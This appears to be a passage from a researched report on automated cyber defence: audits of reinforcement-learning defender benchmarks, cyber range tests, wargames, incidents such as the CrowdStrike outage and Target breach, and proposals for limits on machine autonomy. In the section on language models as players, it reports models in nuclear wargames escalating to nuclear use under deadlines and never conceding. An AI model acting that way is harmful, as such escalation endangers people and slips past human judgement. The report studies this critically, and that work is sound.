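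The simulator deducts one point whenever an agent orders a *Restore*, which returns a machine to a clean state. The challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty, yet it made up 41% of KEEP's loss and about 40 of the 51 points separating the two agents in the audit. H-MARL's lead therefore comes largely from ordering fewer Restores. That may be an advantage, because restoring a machine interrupts someone's work, but a reader of the scores would probably assume that H-MARL was much better at stopping attackers.

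The same agent's score can differ by almost 15 points between two runs on the same 100 starting conditions, because the agent chooses partly at random. That is more than the gap between first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard, which is less than 5 points.

Rice and colleagues then kept the attacker's possible actions the same but made it take full control of machines sooner and spend more of its time doing damage. KEEP's loss rose from 187 to 1,116 and H-MARL's from 136 to 843, about six times as much in each case. Any defender would lose more to this attacker, so poor training doesn't explain the whole increase. But a score against the standard attacker is a poor guide to losses against a more purposeful one.

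The audit also found a fault that could mislead anyone studying how people supervise such agents. If an order reaches an agent that is still busy with its last action, the simulator discards the order without reporting it, but still applies the penalty for a Restore if that was the order. Rice and colleagues had a script supervise both agents against the more damaging attacker. 36% of its orders to H-MARL took effect, compared with 61% for KEEP, and they initially concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct. When the script waited until the agents were free, about 99% of its orders took effect on both, and the script helped both by a similar amount.

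The same fault spoiled a comparison with a simple rule. By KEEP's own criterion, 65% of the rule's Restores were correct, compared with 46% of KEEP's, but the rule scored 333 points worse, almost entirely because of the penalty for Restores. When the rule was changed to wait until agents were free, the audit found no clear difference between the scores.

### Tests on more realistic networks

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, trained agents in a simulator, then moved them to a *cyber range*, a network of virtual machines built for exercises. Their range had 37 machines, while the earlier tests they found had used fewer than ten. An automated attacker spent two hours trying to reach its goals while simulated employees worked on the network. The defender could switch a machine off or block its traffic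 to other parts of the network. Unlike the 2023 agents, these could handle a changing number of machines without retraining.

One trained agent consistently kept total harm lower than a hand-written rule did, counting both the attack and the disruption. The rule also stopped the attacker, but it acted on every alert, so it kept taking harmless machines out of service. Five people with experience reading logs did the same task and kept total harm lowest, and they were better than any of the agents at recognising false alarms.

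This is some of the most direct evidence against the claim that people are too slow, but the test gave them two hours. Nyberg and colleagues chose that limit because the attacker needed about that long to finish if nobody stopped it. Against an attacker who broke out in 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average, the five might have lost their advantage. They were also concentrating on one network that they knew was under attack, unlike analysts on an ordinary shift.

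Du and Kiekintveld's agent lost about half as many points as agents trained with two standard reinforcement-learning methods and the same computing resources. The comparison covered only trained agents, so a simple rule or a person might have done as well or better. Du and Kiekintveld also cite an early CybORG test in which agents trained in the simulator succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching network of virtual machines.

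Researchers have also begun to use language models as defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) put them alongside reinforcement-learning agents in CAGE 4 and examined the reasons the models gave for their actions. An operator can question these reasons, unlike a table of neural-network weights, but a plausible reason may not be what actually caused the action.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a language model monitors a running network and can block traffic, stop programs, change passwords or isolate machines. It starts with administrators' passwords and a full description of the network, as defenders usually know their own network better than an intruder does. In one set of tests, the model also had 30 minutes to strengthen the defences before the attacker began. This head start makes those tests a poor measure of response speed, because the model may have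 closed the attacker's route before there was anything to respond to.

Rice and colleagues know of no organisation that uses an automated defender trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns by trial and error, so it would have to make its early mistakes on a working network or be deployed with behaviour it had learned against scripted attackers.

### Wargames about machine speed

A wrong automatic response within a company harms that company, but one between two armed states could be mistaken for an attack. If each side's software reacts to the other's, a crisis might grow before any leader knows about it.

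*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the US research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. A commander may therefore hand control to a machine to impress an opponent, whether or not the machine is reliable, which is a risk that companies don't face. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended further games. Without a matching game in which the machines were slower, it is hard to know how much of the escalation came from their speed.

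The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a more controlled test in early 2023. In *Algorithmic Stability*, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played a nuclear-armed state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the other did not know them. Everything else was the same, including the rival's moves, which the organisers had fixed in advance to make each round more dangerous than the last.

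The two groups' initial responses did not differ significantly. More than 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and nobody relied on military options alone. The group that didn't know the rival's capabilities made more effort to talk to it. CSIS concludes that this contradicts the view that AI is inherently escalatory.

The result is reassuring about how experienced people behave, but it doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The organisers varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how quickly either side's machines acted. The rival's moves were fixed, so the game could not produce the feedback between machines that people fear. With about 15 players in each group, chance alone could also produce a 35-percentage-point gap in the share choosing a given option, so a fairly large effect could have gone unnoticed.

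In another game, players had to decide how much control to give a machine. Keating (2026), a journalist, describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. At Stanford University's Hoover Institution, congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese commanders during a standoff over Taiwan. They could switch on a system that would coordinate the fleet's defences and fire faster than any person could. It had been 95% accurate in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group required a human order before the system fired, and kept that requirement as the crisis worsened. A few days later in the scenario, the system malfunctioned and killed Americans despite the requirement.

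The organisers had written the malfunction into the script, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. The players' choice is more informative, because they gave up speed, the system's main attraction, even when they might lose ships by waiting. The script then made their approval irrelevant, which illustrates that a rule requiring approval protects nobody if the machine can fire without it.

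In July 2026, members of Congress played a wargame in which they weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on US infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Such an exercise can show lawmakers what decisions they may face. To measure the effect of attack speed, organisers would have to run it repeatedly with faster and slower attacks.

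### Language models as players

Language models make it easier to run a wargame many times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose.

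GPT-5.2 escalated much further with a deadline. Its median peak score rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where threats of a strategic nuclear strike begin at 850 and full nuclear war is 1,000. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Claude's median peak score was about 850 with or without a deadline. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

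Models had as long to think on the last turn as on the first, so these deadlines did not test machine speed. On the last turn, however, a model had nothing to lose by gambling. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect can't be fully separated from that of other scenario details. The result is more relevant to how designers set goals, because a defending agent that loses points only for what happens before the end of an episode may also learn to gamble as the end approaches.

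League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Their AI players simulated a border dispute between two nuclear powers and could describe any move they liked. When the players set their own goals, they found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were launched.

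The cause may therefore be the instructions rather than the model. League and Dawson don't claim to have settled this, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in more than one respect. They propose running one model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the menu separately. More runs of the same model would measure its bias more precisely but wouldn't remove it. In a set of their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the war, which suggests that the model was repeating history instead of responding to the game.

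People and models may also behave differently in the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a US-China scenario, and Payne summarises it as finding the models significantly more aggressive. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, adds that a language model can distort a game further if it decides what each move achieves. A model that tends to expect escalation could then both order a strike and rule that the strike provoked a larger one. Matlin supports using these games to look for faults in AI advisers, but not to inform military plans or policy without a safety case that others can audit.

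Human players have their own biases. League and Dawson observe that games push people towards action much more than real life does, because doing nothing makes a dull game. The Hoover Institution (2023) asks players in its briefing to respect the rules even where they seem unrealistic. Players won't lose a ship or a career, which might make them reckless. It could also make caution easier. Keating's fellow commanders insisted on human approval while in a conference room, where a few seconds' delay could not kill anyone.

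## Incidents in which automatic action failed or was switched off

Acting too fast and acting too late have both been very expensive. In July 2024 CrowdStrike automatically sent its customers a faulty file that crashed millions of computers. In 2013 the retailer Target received correct warnings of an intrusion but didn't act on them, and its staff had reportedly switched off software that could have deleted the intruders' tools.

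### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on customers' machines, and the company updates it in two ways. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor, which include its machine learning models, in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind of update, *Rapid Response Content*, gives the existing sensor new patterns of behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sent this content to all customers at once. Its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says the company designed the content to respond to new threats "at operational speed".

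Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, defended the need for speed at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives in September 2024. He wrote in his testimony that the company tries to contain attackers before they break out, and that what it learns from an attack on one customer helps protect the others. CrowdStrike was releasing 10 to 12 content updates a day.

The update of 19 July looked for misuse of *named pipes*, which Windows programs use to exchange data. In its first report, CrowdStrike said the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, while Meyers told the hearing that it concerned a new threat. Neither account mentions an attack in progress that would have succeeded if the update had arrived a few hours later.

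CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the sensor's definitions file, which let a named-pipe pattern check 21 values, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as the 21st field of every pattern contained a *wildcard*, which accepts any value. One of the two patterns sent on 19 July required a specific value there. To check it, the sensor read memory beyond the end of the 20-value list and crashed.

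The fault had been in the sensor since February, and four kinds of check had missed it:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All the test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test pattern was designed to match any value |
| Four releases in March and April | None of them used the 21st field |
| Automatic validation of the July file | The validation program assumed the sensor would supply 21 items |

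CrowdStrike released the July patterns partly because the earlier ones had worked. But further successful releases would not have exposed the fault if they all had a wildcard in the same place.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike's sensor runs partly in the *kernel*, the core of Windows. An ordinary program that reads the wrong memory usually crashes alone, but the same error in the kernel stops the whole computer. The sensor also loads early in start-up to catch malware that does the same, so some machines crashed again at each restart before they could download the corrected file.

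CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, an average of almost 110,000 for each minute the file was available. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Members of Congress described grounded flights, cancelled medical procedures and emergency calls that did not connect.

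Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the file. At first, staff had to repair machines by hand, and some machines needed recovery keys to unlock their encrypted disks. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. Meanwhile, criminals circulated fake repair manuals and fake updates that contained malware.

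An operator can easily reconnect one isolated computer, as Hutchins points out, but a mistake is much harder to reverse when it disables the software needed to reverse it.

At the hearing, Representative Mark Green asked whether AI had decided to launch the update. Meyers replied that it had not and that the release was part of a standard process. CrowdStrike also describes the patterns as separate from the sensor's AI detection. The outage happened because CrowdStrike automatically sent untested content to millions of machines at once. A more accurate model would not have prevented it, since no model had mistaken harmless activity for an attack. A new machine learning model distributed in the same way could cause similar damage, even if its judgements were accurate.

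If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and paused before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, even if it had still needed 78 minutes to withdraw the file. The number would probably have been lower still, because a crash is easy to notice. A trial on the company's own Windows computers might also have revealed the fault before any customer received the file. The pause would have delayed detection of the new techniques at other customers.

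To slow the spread of any future fault, CrowdStrike now releases this content in stages, starting internally. Customers can receive it early, wait for general release, delay it further or refuse it, and Meyers told the hearing that the company cannot override their choice. Customers who delay updates also delay their protection. To address the original fault, CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, added a check that stops the sensor reading past the end of the list, and began testing every field with specific values.

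Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages and built a way to restore computers automatically to a working state.

Security companies still disagree about whether their software should run in the kernel. Some competitors consider it dangerous and prefer to deploy updates where an error would stop only one application. Meyers argued that without kernel access, security software could not see everything on the machine or reliably stop intruders from disabling it. Both arguments have merit, because kernel access makes the sensor harder for an attacker to disable but also makes its errors more destructive.

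The argument over who should pay for the CrowdStrike outage has also lasted for years. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that United is suing Homesite for $5 million towards its losses. United says seven other insurers paid. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that US authorities have closed a separate investigation into Delta's disruption.

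### Target's unheeded alerts

The Target breach is the best-known case in which security software correctly raised an alarm and people failed to act. The Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff reconstructed it in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), mainly from press reports and analyses by security companies. Target's chief financial officer supplied some of the dates in testimony to Congress.

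| Date in 2013 | What the attackers did | What Target's software and staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Entered Target's network, reportedly with a contractor's stolen password | |
| 15 to 28 November | Installed card-stealing malware on a few cash registers | Antivirus software detected malicious behaviour around 28 November |
| 30 November | Had infected most registers; installed tools for sending the data out | FireEye, a malware detection system, raised alerts |
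| 2 to 3 December | Updated the tools and began sending data out | FireEye raised more alerts |
| 12 December | | The Justice Department warned Target, which began to investigate |
| 15 December | | Target removed the malware from nearly all US registers |

The attackers took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers. Mulligan (2014), in *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches*, said at least 12 million people were in both groups, so the total was at most 98 million. Senate staff reported "as many as 110 million" because they added the two figures without subtracting the overlap.

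It is less clear who decided not to act, and why. According to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, summarised in a Reuters story that NDTV published as *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, the alerts went from FireEye to a Target team in Bangalore and then to headquarters in Minneapolis. MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) quotes the magazine's conclusion that Minneapolis "didn't react to the sirens". But Target's spokeswoman told Reuters that staff had evaluated a small amount of the intruders' activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up".

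If Target's account is right, an operator looked at the evidence and misjudged it. A faster operator might have made the same mistake sooner.

The volume of activity helps explain the mistake. Mulligan testified that Target logged more than a billion activities a day, which software narrowed to a few hundred events for the security operations centre. Staff then opened dozens of cases a day. FireEye had given the threat the generic name "malware.binary", and two outside experts with FireEye experience told Reuters that Target probably received hundreds of similar alerts daily, though they were guessing. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes Businessweek's view that the alarms should have been "impossible to miss", which is much easier to believe in hindsight.

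### Would automatic deletion have helped?

Target's FireEye security system could delete malicious software automatically. Two people who had audited the system's role in the breach at Target told Businessweek that the company's security team had switched this function off before the attack. A Senate staff report repeats the claim but cites the magazine, so it is not independent confirmation.

Experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers switched off its automatic deletion function, because it was known for flagging legitimate data and could interrupt email and web traffic. This could be a reasonable choice. Suppose the system raises 300 alerts a day, or about 110,000 a year, and one intrusion a year would cost $100 million if staff missed it. If they have a 10% chance of missing it, relying on them costs an average of $10 million a year, or about $91 per alert. If automatic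 deletion would stop every such intrusion, it would save money only if each deletion cost less than $91 on average, including the disruption from mistakes. If staff have a 50% chance of missing the intrusion, the limit rises to about $460. The decision therefore depends on how often staff miss real attacks, which few organisations know.

Senate staff wrote that automatic deletion could have blocked the tools used to send out the data. The attackers installed three versions of these tools on 30 November and updated them twice. FireEye reportedly raised an alert each time, so it might have deleted them all. But the card-stealing malware was already on most registers, and the attackers could have tried another tool. Deletion would probably have delayed the theft, but might not have ended it without a human investigation.

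Target's operators also had more time to respond than the case's reputation suggests. The attackers began transferring data out on 2 December, two days after FireEye's first alerts. An operator could have investigated for a whole day and isolated the affected server before the transfers began. Acting on 5 December could have prevented much of the loss, because the transfers continued for about two weeks. Human inaction did severe damage, but Target did not need a response within seconds, so automatic deletion would mainly have protected it against a wrong human judgement.

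Other measures might have stopped the attack without anyone having to judge a particular alert. The contractor reportedly used free anti-malware software that did not scan continuously. The attackers sent data in plain text to outside servers, at least one of them in Russia, and a list of approved destinations could have blocked that transfer. Target later separated parts of its network more strictly, required a second form of identification from more users, and sped up installation of software that lets only approved programs run on its registers. That software also blocks automatically, but a register needs few programs, so a fixed list should cause fewer false alarms there than on an office computer.

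### MonsterMind and automatic retaliation

In August 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's secrets, described a programme called MonsterMind that would have acted on other people's networks rather than the defender's own. He did so in an interview with the journalist James Bamford for Wired magazine, reprinted as Bamford (2014), in *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World*.

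Reason's *New Snowden Profile in Wired Reveals New NSA Secrets Like 'MonsterMind'* quotes an interview about MonsterMind, software that would constantly look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign attack and block the attack from entering the country. According to the interview, similar programs had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

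The public evidence doesn't establish that MonsterMind ever operated. The Moscow Times' *Snowden* (2014) describes it as under development, and The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* describes it as planned. Both rely on the same interview, so their agreement adds no independent support. Neither account specifies what "fire back" meant. It could have meant flooding an attacking computer with traffic, disabling it or damaging the network behind it, and these would carry very different risks. Without technical documents, outsiders cannot tell what level of confidence the software would have required before firing back, or whether officials would have kept that feature.

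Snowden objected to automatic counterattacks because attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries. Someone in one country breaks into a computer in a second and uses it to attack a third. The victim sees the address of the hijacked computer, and a counterattack hits its owner, who may know nothing about the attack. The Target thieves reportedly moved stolen data through compromised servers in Miami and Brazil, so an automatic counterattack could have damaged the systems of other victims.

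A detector can correctly identify an attack but still direct a counterattack at the wrong target. Suppose 99% of the traffic it calls hostile is hostile, but in three out of four attacks the computer that appears to be the source belongs to an innocent party. Only about 25% of its counterattacks would hit the right target. An attacker who wanted to start a conflict between two other countries could lower that figure further by routing attacks through a computer in one of them. More training on attack traffic would not necessarily help, since the traffic may contain no reliable evidence of who sent it.

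Retaliation also benefits less from speed than blocking does. If MonsterMind had already blocked an attack, waiting an hour to strike back would usually have done little harm, while a mistaken strike on a hospital or a government network could have been disastrous. Waiting would do more harm if the attacker were hitting many networks at once and the software could not block every attack, but even then, striking the wrong computer might not stop the attacker.

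### Patriot and Vincennes

Research on automation often draws on two military cases in which people had only minutes to decide. The setting was very different from a security operations centre, but official investigators examined both cases in unusual detail.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, and its software classifies them. On 23 March one battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile designed to attack radar sites. The aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications that would have given its crew more information about the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide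 whether to fire, and accepted the software's classification.

British investigators concluded that if the crew had held fire, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was heading for them, so waiting seemed dangerous. The investigators also criticised the classification criteria as too broad for the threat in Iraq, because they covered radar-attacking missiles from around the world.

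On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. By later accounts, an officer had ordered the launchers made ready while the system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired without a separate order. The crew may have believed that they still had to decide whether to fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and there were nine ballistic missile attacks. Not every flight passed a Patriot battery, but if the system had misidentified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles for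 nine real ones. The same base-rate problem fills security queues with false alerts.

The other case is usually cited as an example of too little trust in a machine. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues, who tested how cadets responded to wrong advice, write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

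The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version of that claim. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification signal, but it could not determine the type of aircraft, so the crew had to. Crew members reported that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The captain, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

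The crew might have found the error if they had spent another minute comparing the reports with the recorded altitude, but if the aircraft had been an attacking fighter, that delay might have left the ship too little time to respond. The case shows that people may keep a mistaken belief despite correct data on a screen, especially when they are under attack. It is weaker evidence that an automatic system would have decided better, because Aegis had not made the identification that the crew got wrong.

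The two cases make it hard to set a general rule for how much operators should trust automated systems. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado should have doubted the software's classification, and the Vincennes crew should have checked their beliefs against the data. Neither crew could have known this from the machine's reputation. They needed evidence about the particular aircraft and time to examine it.

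### Locked out by a false alert

Microsoft's Entra service manages sign-ins for organisations and can block users automatically when it rates their accounts as high risk. In April 2025 Microsoft discovered that it had been improperly storing some users' sign-in tokens, the digital keys that keep a person logged in, in its internal logs. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which accidentally generated alerts that those users' passwords might have leaked.

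Microsoft issued the false alerts over about five hours on 20 April. Entra locked out legitimate staff at organisations that had set it to block high-risk users. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had misused the tokens. The customers had chosen the blocking rule, and the software applied it to Microsoft's false alerts without anyone reviewing the result. A person who saw many unrelated accounts receive the same warning at once might have suspected a common error before blocking them.

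Entra uses machine learning to assess some risks, but Microsoft traced these alerts to its own cancellation procedure. The incident is therefore good evidence that automatic account controls can act on false information, but it helps little in estimating how often machine learning models misjudge users. There are few well-documented public cases of models misjudging users, which may reflect what companies disclose as much as how their models perform.

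### The cases nobody publishes

An outage that grounds aircraft is impossible to hide, but a wrong lockout that an administrator reverses after ten minutes may be known only to the company's help desk. Successful automatic containment is also hard for outsiders to see. If FireEye had deleted the intruders' tools and Target had then removed the intruders, the event might have been one of dozens of cases closed that day, with no breach for the Senate to investigate.

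Published cases cannot provide a failure rate. At 10 to 12 updates a day, CrowdStrike would release about 4,000 a year, and Meyers testified that the company had gone a decade without a comparable incident, so the failure rate per update was evidently very low. But the 2024 outage could have done more harm than many successful updates prevented, and nobody has published that comparison. Companies that kept FireEye's automatic deletion on would be a useful comparison for Target, but they would have to report both the attacks it stopped and the legitimate work it interrupted.

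Near misses are even harder to count, because the people involved may not recognise them. CrowdStrike's sensor contained its fault for almost five months while every release appeared to work. Staff at Target may have correctly dismissed many earlier alerts for the same reasons they dismissed the one about the breach. Investigators who start from the breach see only the last decision, so the reasoning behind it looks worse than it may have been on an ordinary day.

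The people who write these accounts often have an interest in how the failures are described as well. CrowdStrike and Target explained their own failures while facing customers, legislators and possible lawsuits. Businessweek's sources on Target included former employees, who may have known the systems well but may also have had grievances. CrowdStrike's technical explanation is easier to trust than either Target's account or Businessweek's, because it identifies a specific fault and the changes that corrected it. No comparable public record shows what Target's analysts saw on 30 November, or why they decided it could wait.

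## Proposals for what a machine may do without approval

Most proposals for automatic response let software take some actions alone and reserve others for people. They differ on which actions belong in each group and on how much a person's approval can achieve.

### Removing the approval step

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argues against requiring human approval. According to the article, AI can collect and sort evidence almost instantly, but the response still moves at human speed if a person has to decide what to do, so an opponent who lets software decide will always be faster.

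The article's main evidence is the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. The average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that later in 2026 the average will fall to one hour, and that by 2028 it will fall to one minute.

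These figures are about patching. If attackers need a day to exploit a flaw, an hour's review of the patch uses about 4% of the time available, and if they need an hour, it uses all of it. But that time is measured to the first attack anywhere in the world, and most organisations are not the first victim. Review is also a small part of the present delay, since Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Sending out patches without review also risks another failure like the CrowdStrike outage.

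The article also makes an argument that doesn't depend on speed. If a reviewer repeats the AI's analysis, the AI saves little time, but without that check, approval adds little safety. The author compares this to Microsoft's "digital escort" programme, which ProPublica exposed in 2025. Engineers in China maintained US government cloud systems, but Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, so less skilled Americans entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. Such approval slows the work and gives investigators someone to blame, but it doesn't make the changes safer.

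A reviewer can still contribute without repeating the analysis, by supplying local knowledge, as the university analysts did about students' tunnels, or by noticing that many alerts share a harmless cause. The author accepts that such checks catch real errors, and rejects full autonomy for systems that testing hasn't shown to be trustworthy. The author asks only that organisations either give reviewers enough time and a narrow enough task to do the job properly, or admit that the decision is automatic and design controls for that.

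In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) urges defenders to "take AI off the leash". Aubley runs Sevii, a company that sells autonomous defence software. Yet the software Aubley describes acts alone only on low-risk machines, and people still approve isolating, restarting or patching high-value ones. Aubley also says that attackers get an average head start of 241 days. If so, removing a ten-minute approval would shorten that head start by about 0.003%, and nearly all the improvement would have to come from noticing attacks sooner.

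A better reason for near-total autonomy is that there may be nobody available to approve an action. Lohn and colleagues quote a NATO research group that wants software agents to find enemy malware on military networks and destroy or degrade it "mostly autonomously", because cyber specialists will always be scarce on the battlefield. This argument would hold even for slow attacks, since a vehicle with no specialist aboard can't wait for one, but it is weak for a company with an analyst on duty.

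### Keeping a person in charge of live systems

Durbin (2026), in *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, wants human approval to be the default for any AI that can act on an organisation's systems or data. Durbin, who writes for the Information Security Forum, worries most that an early error can grow, because the result of one automatic action becomes part of the data for the next decision.

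Suppose software wrongly isolates a file server. Dozens of computers that depend on it repeatedly try and fail to connect, which looks like an intruder searching the network, so the software isolates them too. Each decision fits the evidence, but the software produced that evidence by isolating the server. A person who knew about the first isolation could probably stop the sequence.

Durbin makes an exception for automatic containment in the first few seconds of an attack, provided the software hands over to people as soon as its confidence falls or the stakes rise. Confidence is a poor safeguard against feedback, because each new batch of failed connections would raise it. A cap on the number of machines the software may isolate would be more dependable.

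The main objection is that an organisation that requires approval for every action, but can't staff a desk around the clock, can't respond to night-time intruders until morning. Durbin's exception covers only the first few seconds, while the average criminal group takes 29 minutes to reach a second machine.

Durbin also recommends drills in which the tools are wrong, slow or compromised, so that staff learn to question them. This seems sensible, but one drill may not be enough. In the experiment with greenhouse gas figures, people who saw the AI fail three times at the start were no better at catching its later errors.

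### Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

One compromise is to let software take reversible steps on its own and require human approval for the rest. An article in The Cipher Brief calls for policies that distinguish actions by whether they can be undone and whether their effects are contained. Aubley instead proposes different rules for workstations, production servers and critical infrastructure.

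When a mistake does harm only until someone reverses it, checking an action afterwards protects almost as well as checking it beforehand. If an analyst reconnects a wrongly isolated laptop after 20 minutes, its user loses 20 minutes. But delaying every isolation by 20 minutes for approval would, on the earlier estimate, give half of attackers time to reach another machine.

However, people can reverse an action without reversing its consequences. A hospital can reconnect a ward's computers, but a patient's treatment may already have been delayed. People also have to notice a mistake before they can reverse it. The table therefore covers how far a mistake spreads and how much harm a delay does, as well as whether people can undo the action. The last column is a judgement about an ordinary organisation, and a hospital or a power company might reasonably choose differently.

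| Action | Can people undo it? | Whom a mistake affects | Cost of waiting for approval | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address | Yes, in seconds | Usually few people, but many if several services share the address | Moderate: the attacker can keep sending commands, but could also change address after a block | Automatic, with an expiry time and a list of addresses the software may not block |
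| Isolate a laptop | Yes, in minutes, if its security software still works | One user | High: the attacker may reach other machines | Automatic, up to a fixed number of machines |
| Lock an administrator's account | Yes, if another administrator can still sign in | Everyone who needs that administrator, especially in an emergency | Very high: the account may open most of the network | Automatic on strong evidence, with a separate emergency account |
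| Shut down a control system | Only partly: the computers restart, but physical damage or lost production may be permanent | Staff, customers and possibly the public | Anything from slight to catastrophic | A person, apart from fixed safety mechanisms that engineers have tested |
| Strike back at an attacker's computer | Often not | The owner of a hijacked computer, or another country | Usually low, if the defender has already blocked the attack | A person with legal authority, usually in government |

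Administrator accounts are a hard case because acting late and acting wrongly can both do serious harm. Software could take a smaller step first, such as ending the account's open sessions and requiring a second form of identification. That would stop an attacker who had only the password, and delay a genuine administrator by about a minute.

Smaller steps are also possible for a control system. Lohn and colleagues point out that defenders can slow a network or switch to manual operation during an attack to give people time to keep up. A factory might cut off remote access but keep the machinery running while an engineer decides whether to stop it.

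Striking back at an attacker is the clearest case for requiring human approval. In the United States and Britain, a company that broke into an attacker's computer would usually be committing a crime, however accurate its software was.

A policy that authorises isolation also needs to limit how many machines can be isolated, because isolating every laptop in a hospital could do as much harm as shutting down a control system.

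### Setting the limits in advance

When software acts without approval, it is less clear who should answer for the result. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a July paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, describes a "governance latency gap", which arises when a system can operate safely only by acting faster than people can judge, authorise or account for the action. In the paper's example, software may have to isolate a compromised electricity substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading, while regulatory procedures take minutes or longer.

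Most rules assume that somebody made a decision. After a blackout, a regulator may ask who isolated part of the network and find that nobody did so at the time. Yazdinejad and colleagues would therefore hold people accountable for the limits they set beforehand instead of for approving each action. An organisation would write these limits down as an *autonomy envelope*, which specifies:

- actions the software may take, such as isolating part of a computer network or limiting traffic
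- equipment it may not alter without emergency authority, such as protection relays, which disconnect faulty electrical equipment
- how long an automatic action may last before a person has to renew it
- a safe state to fall back on if sensors fail or confidence drops.

A second rule, the *escalation threshold*, determines when the software must ask for authorisation or continue with reduced powers. It must do so if

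t > T, or confidence < τ_C, or risk > τ_R, or externality > τ_X

Here t appears to be the time the software has been acting alone, and externality means the effect on other organisations. Operators and regulators choose the limits, which are T and the three τ values. For example, software that was 97% confident of an attack might isolate an internal network by itself but would need approval to block a connection that a neighbouring power company also used.

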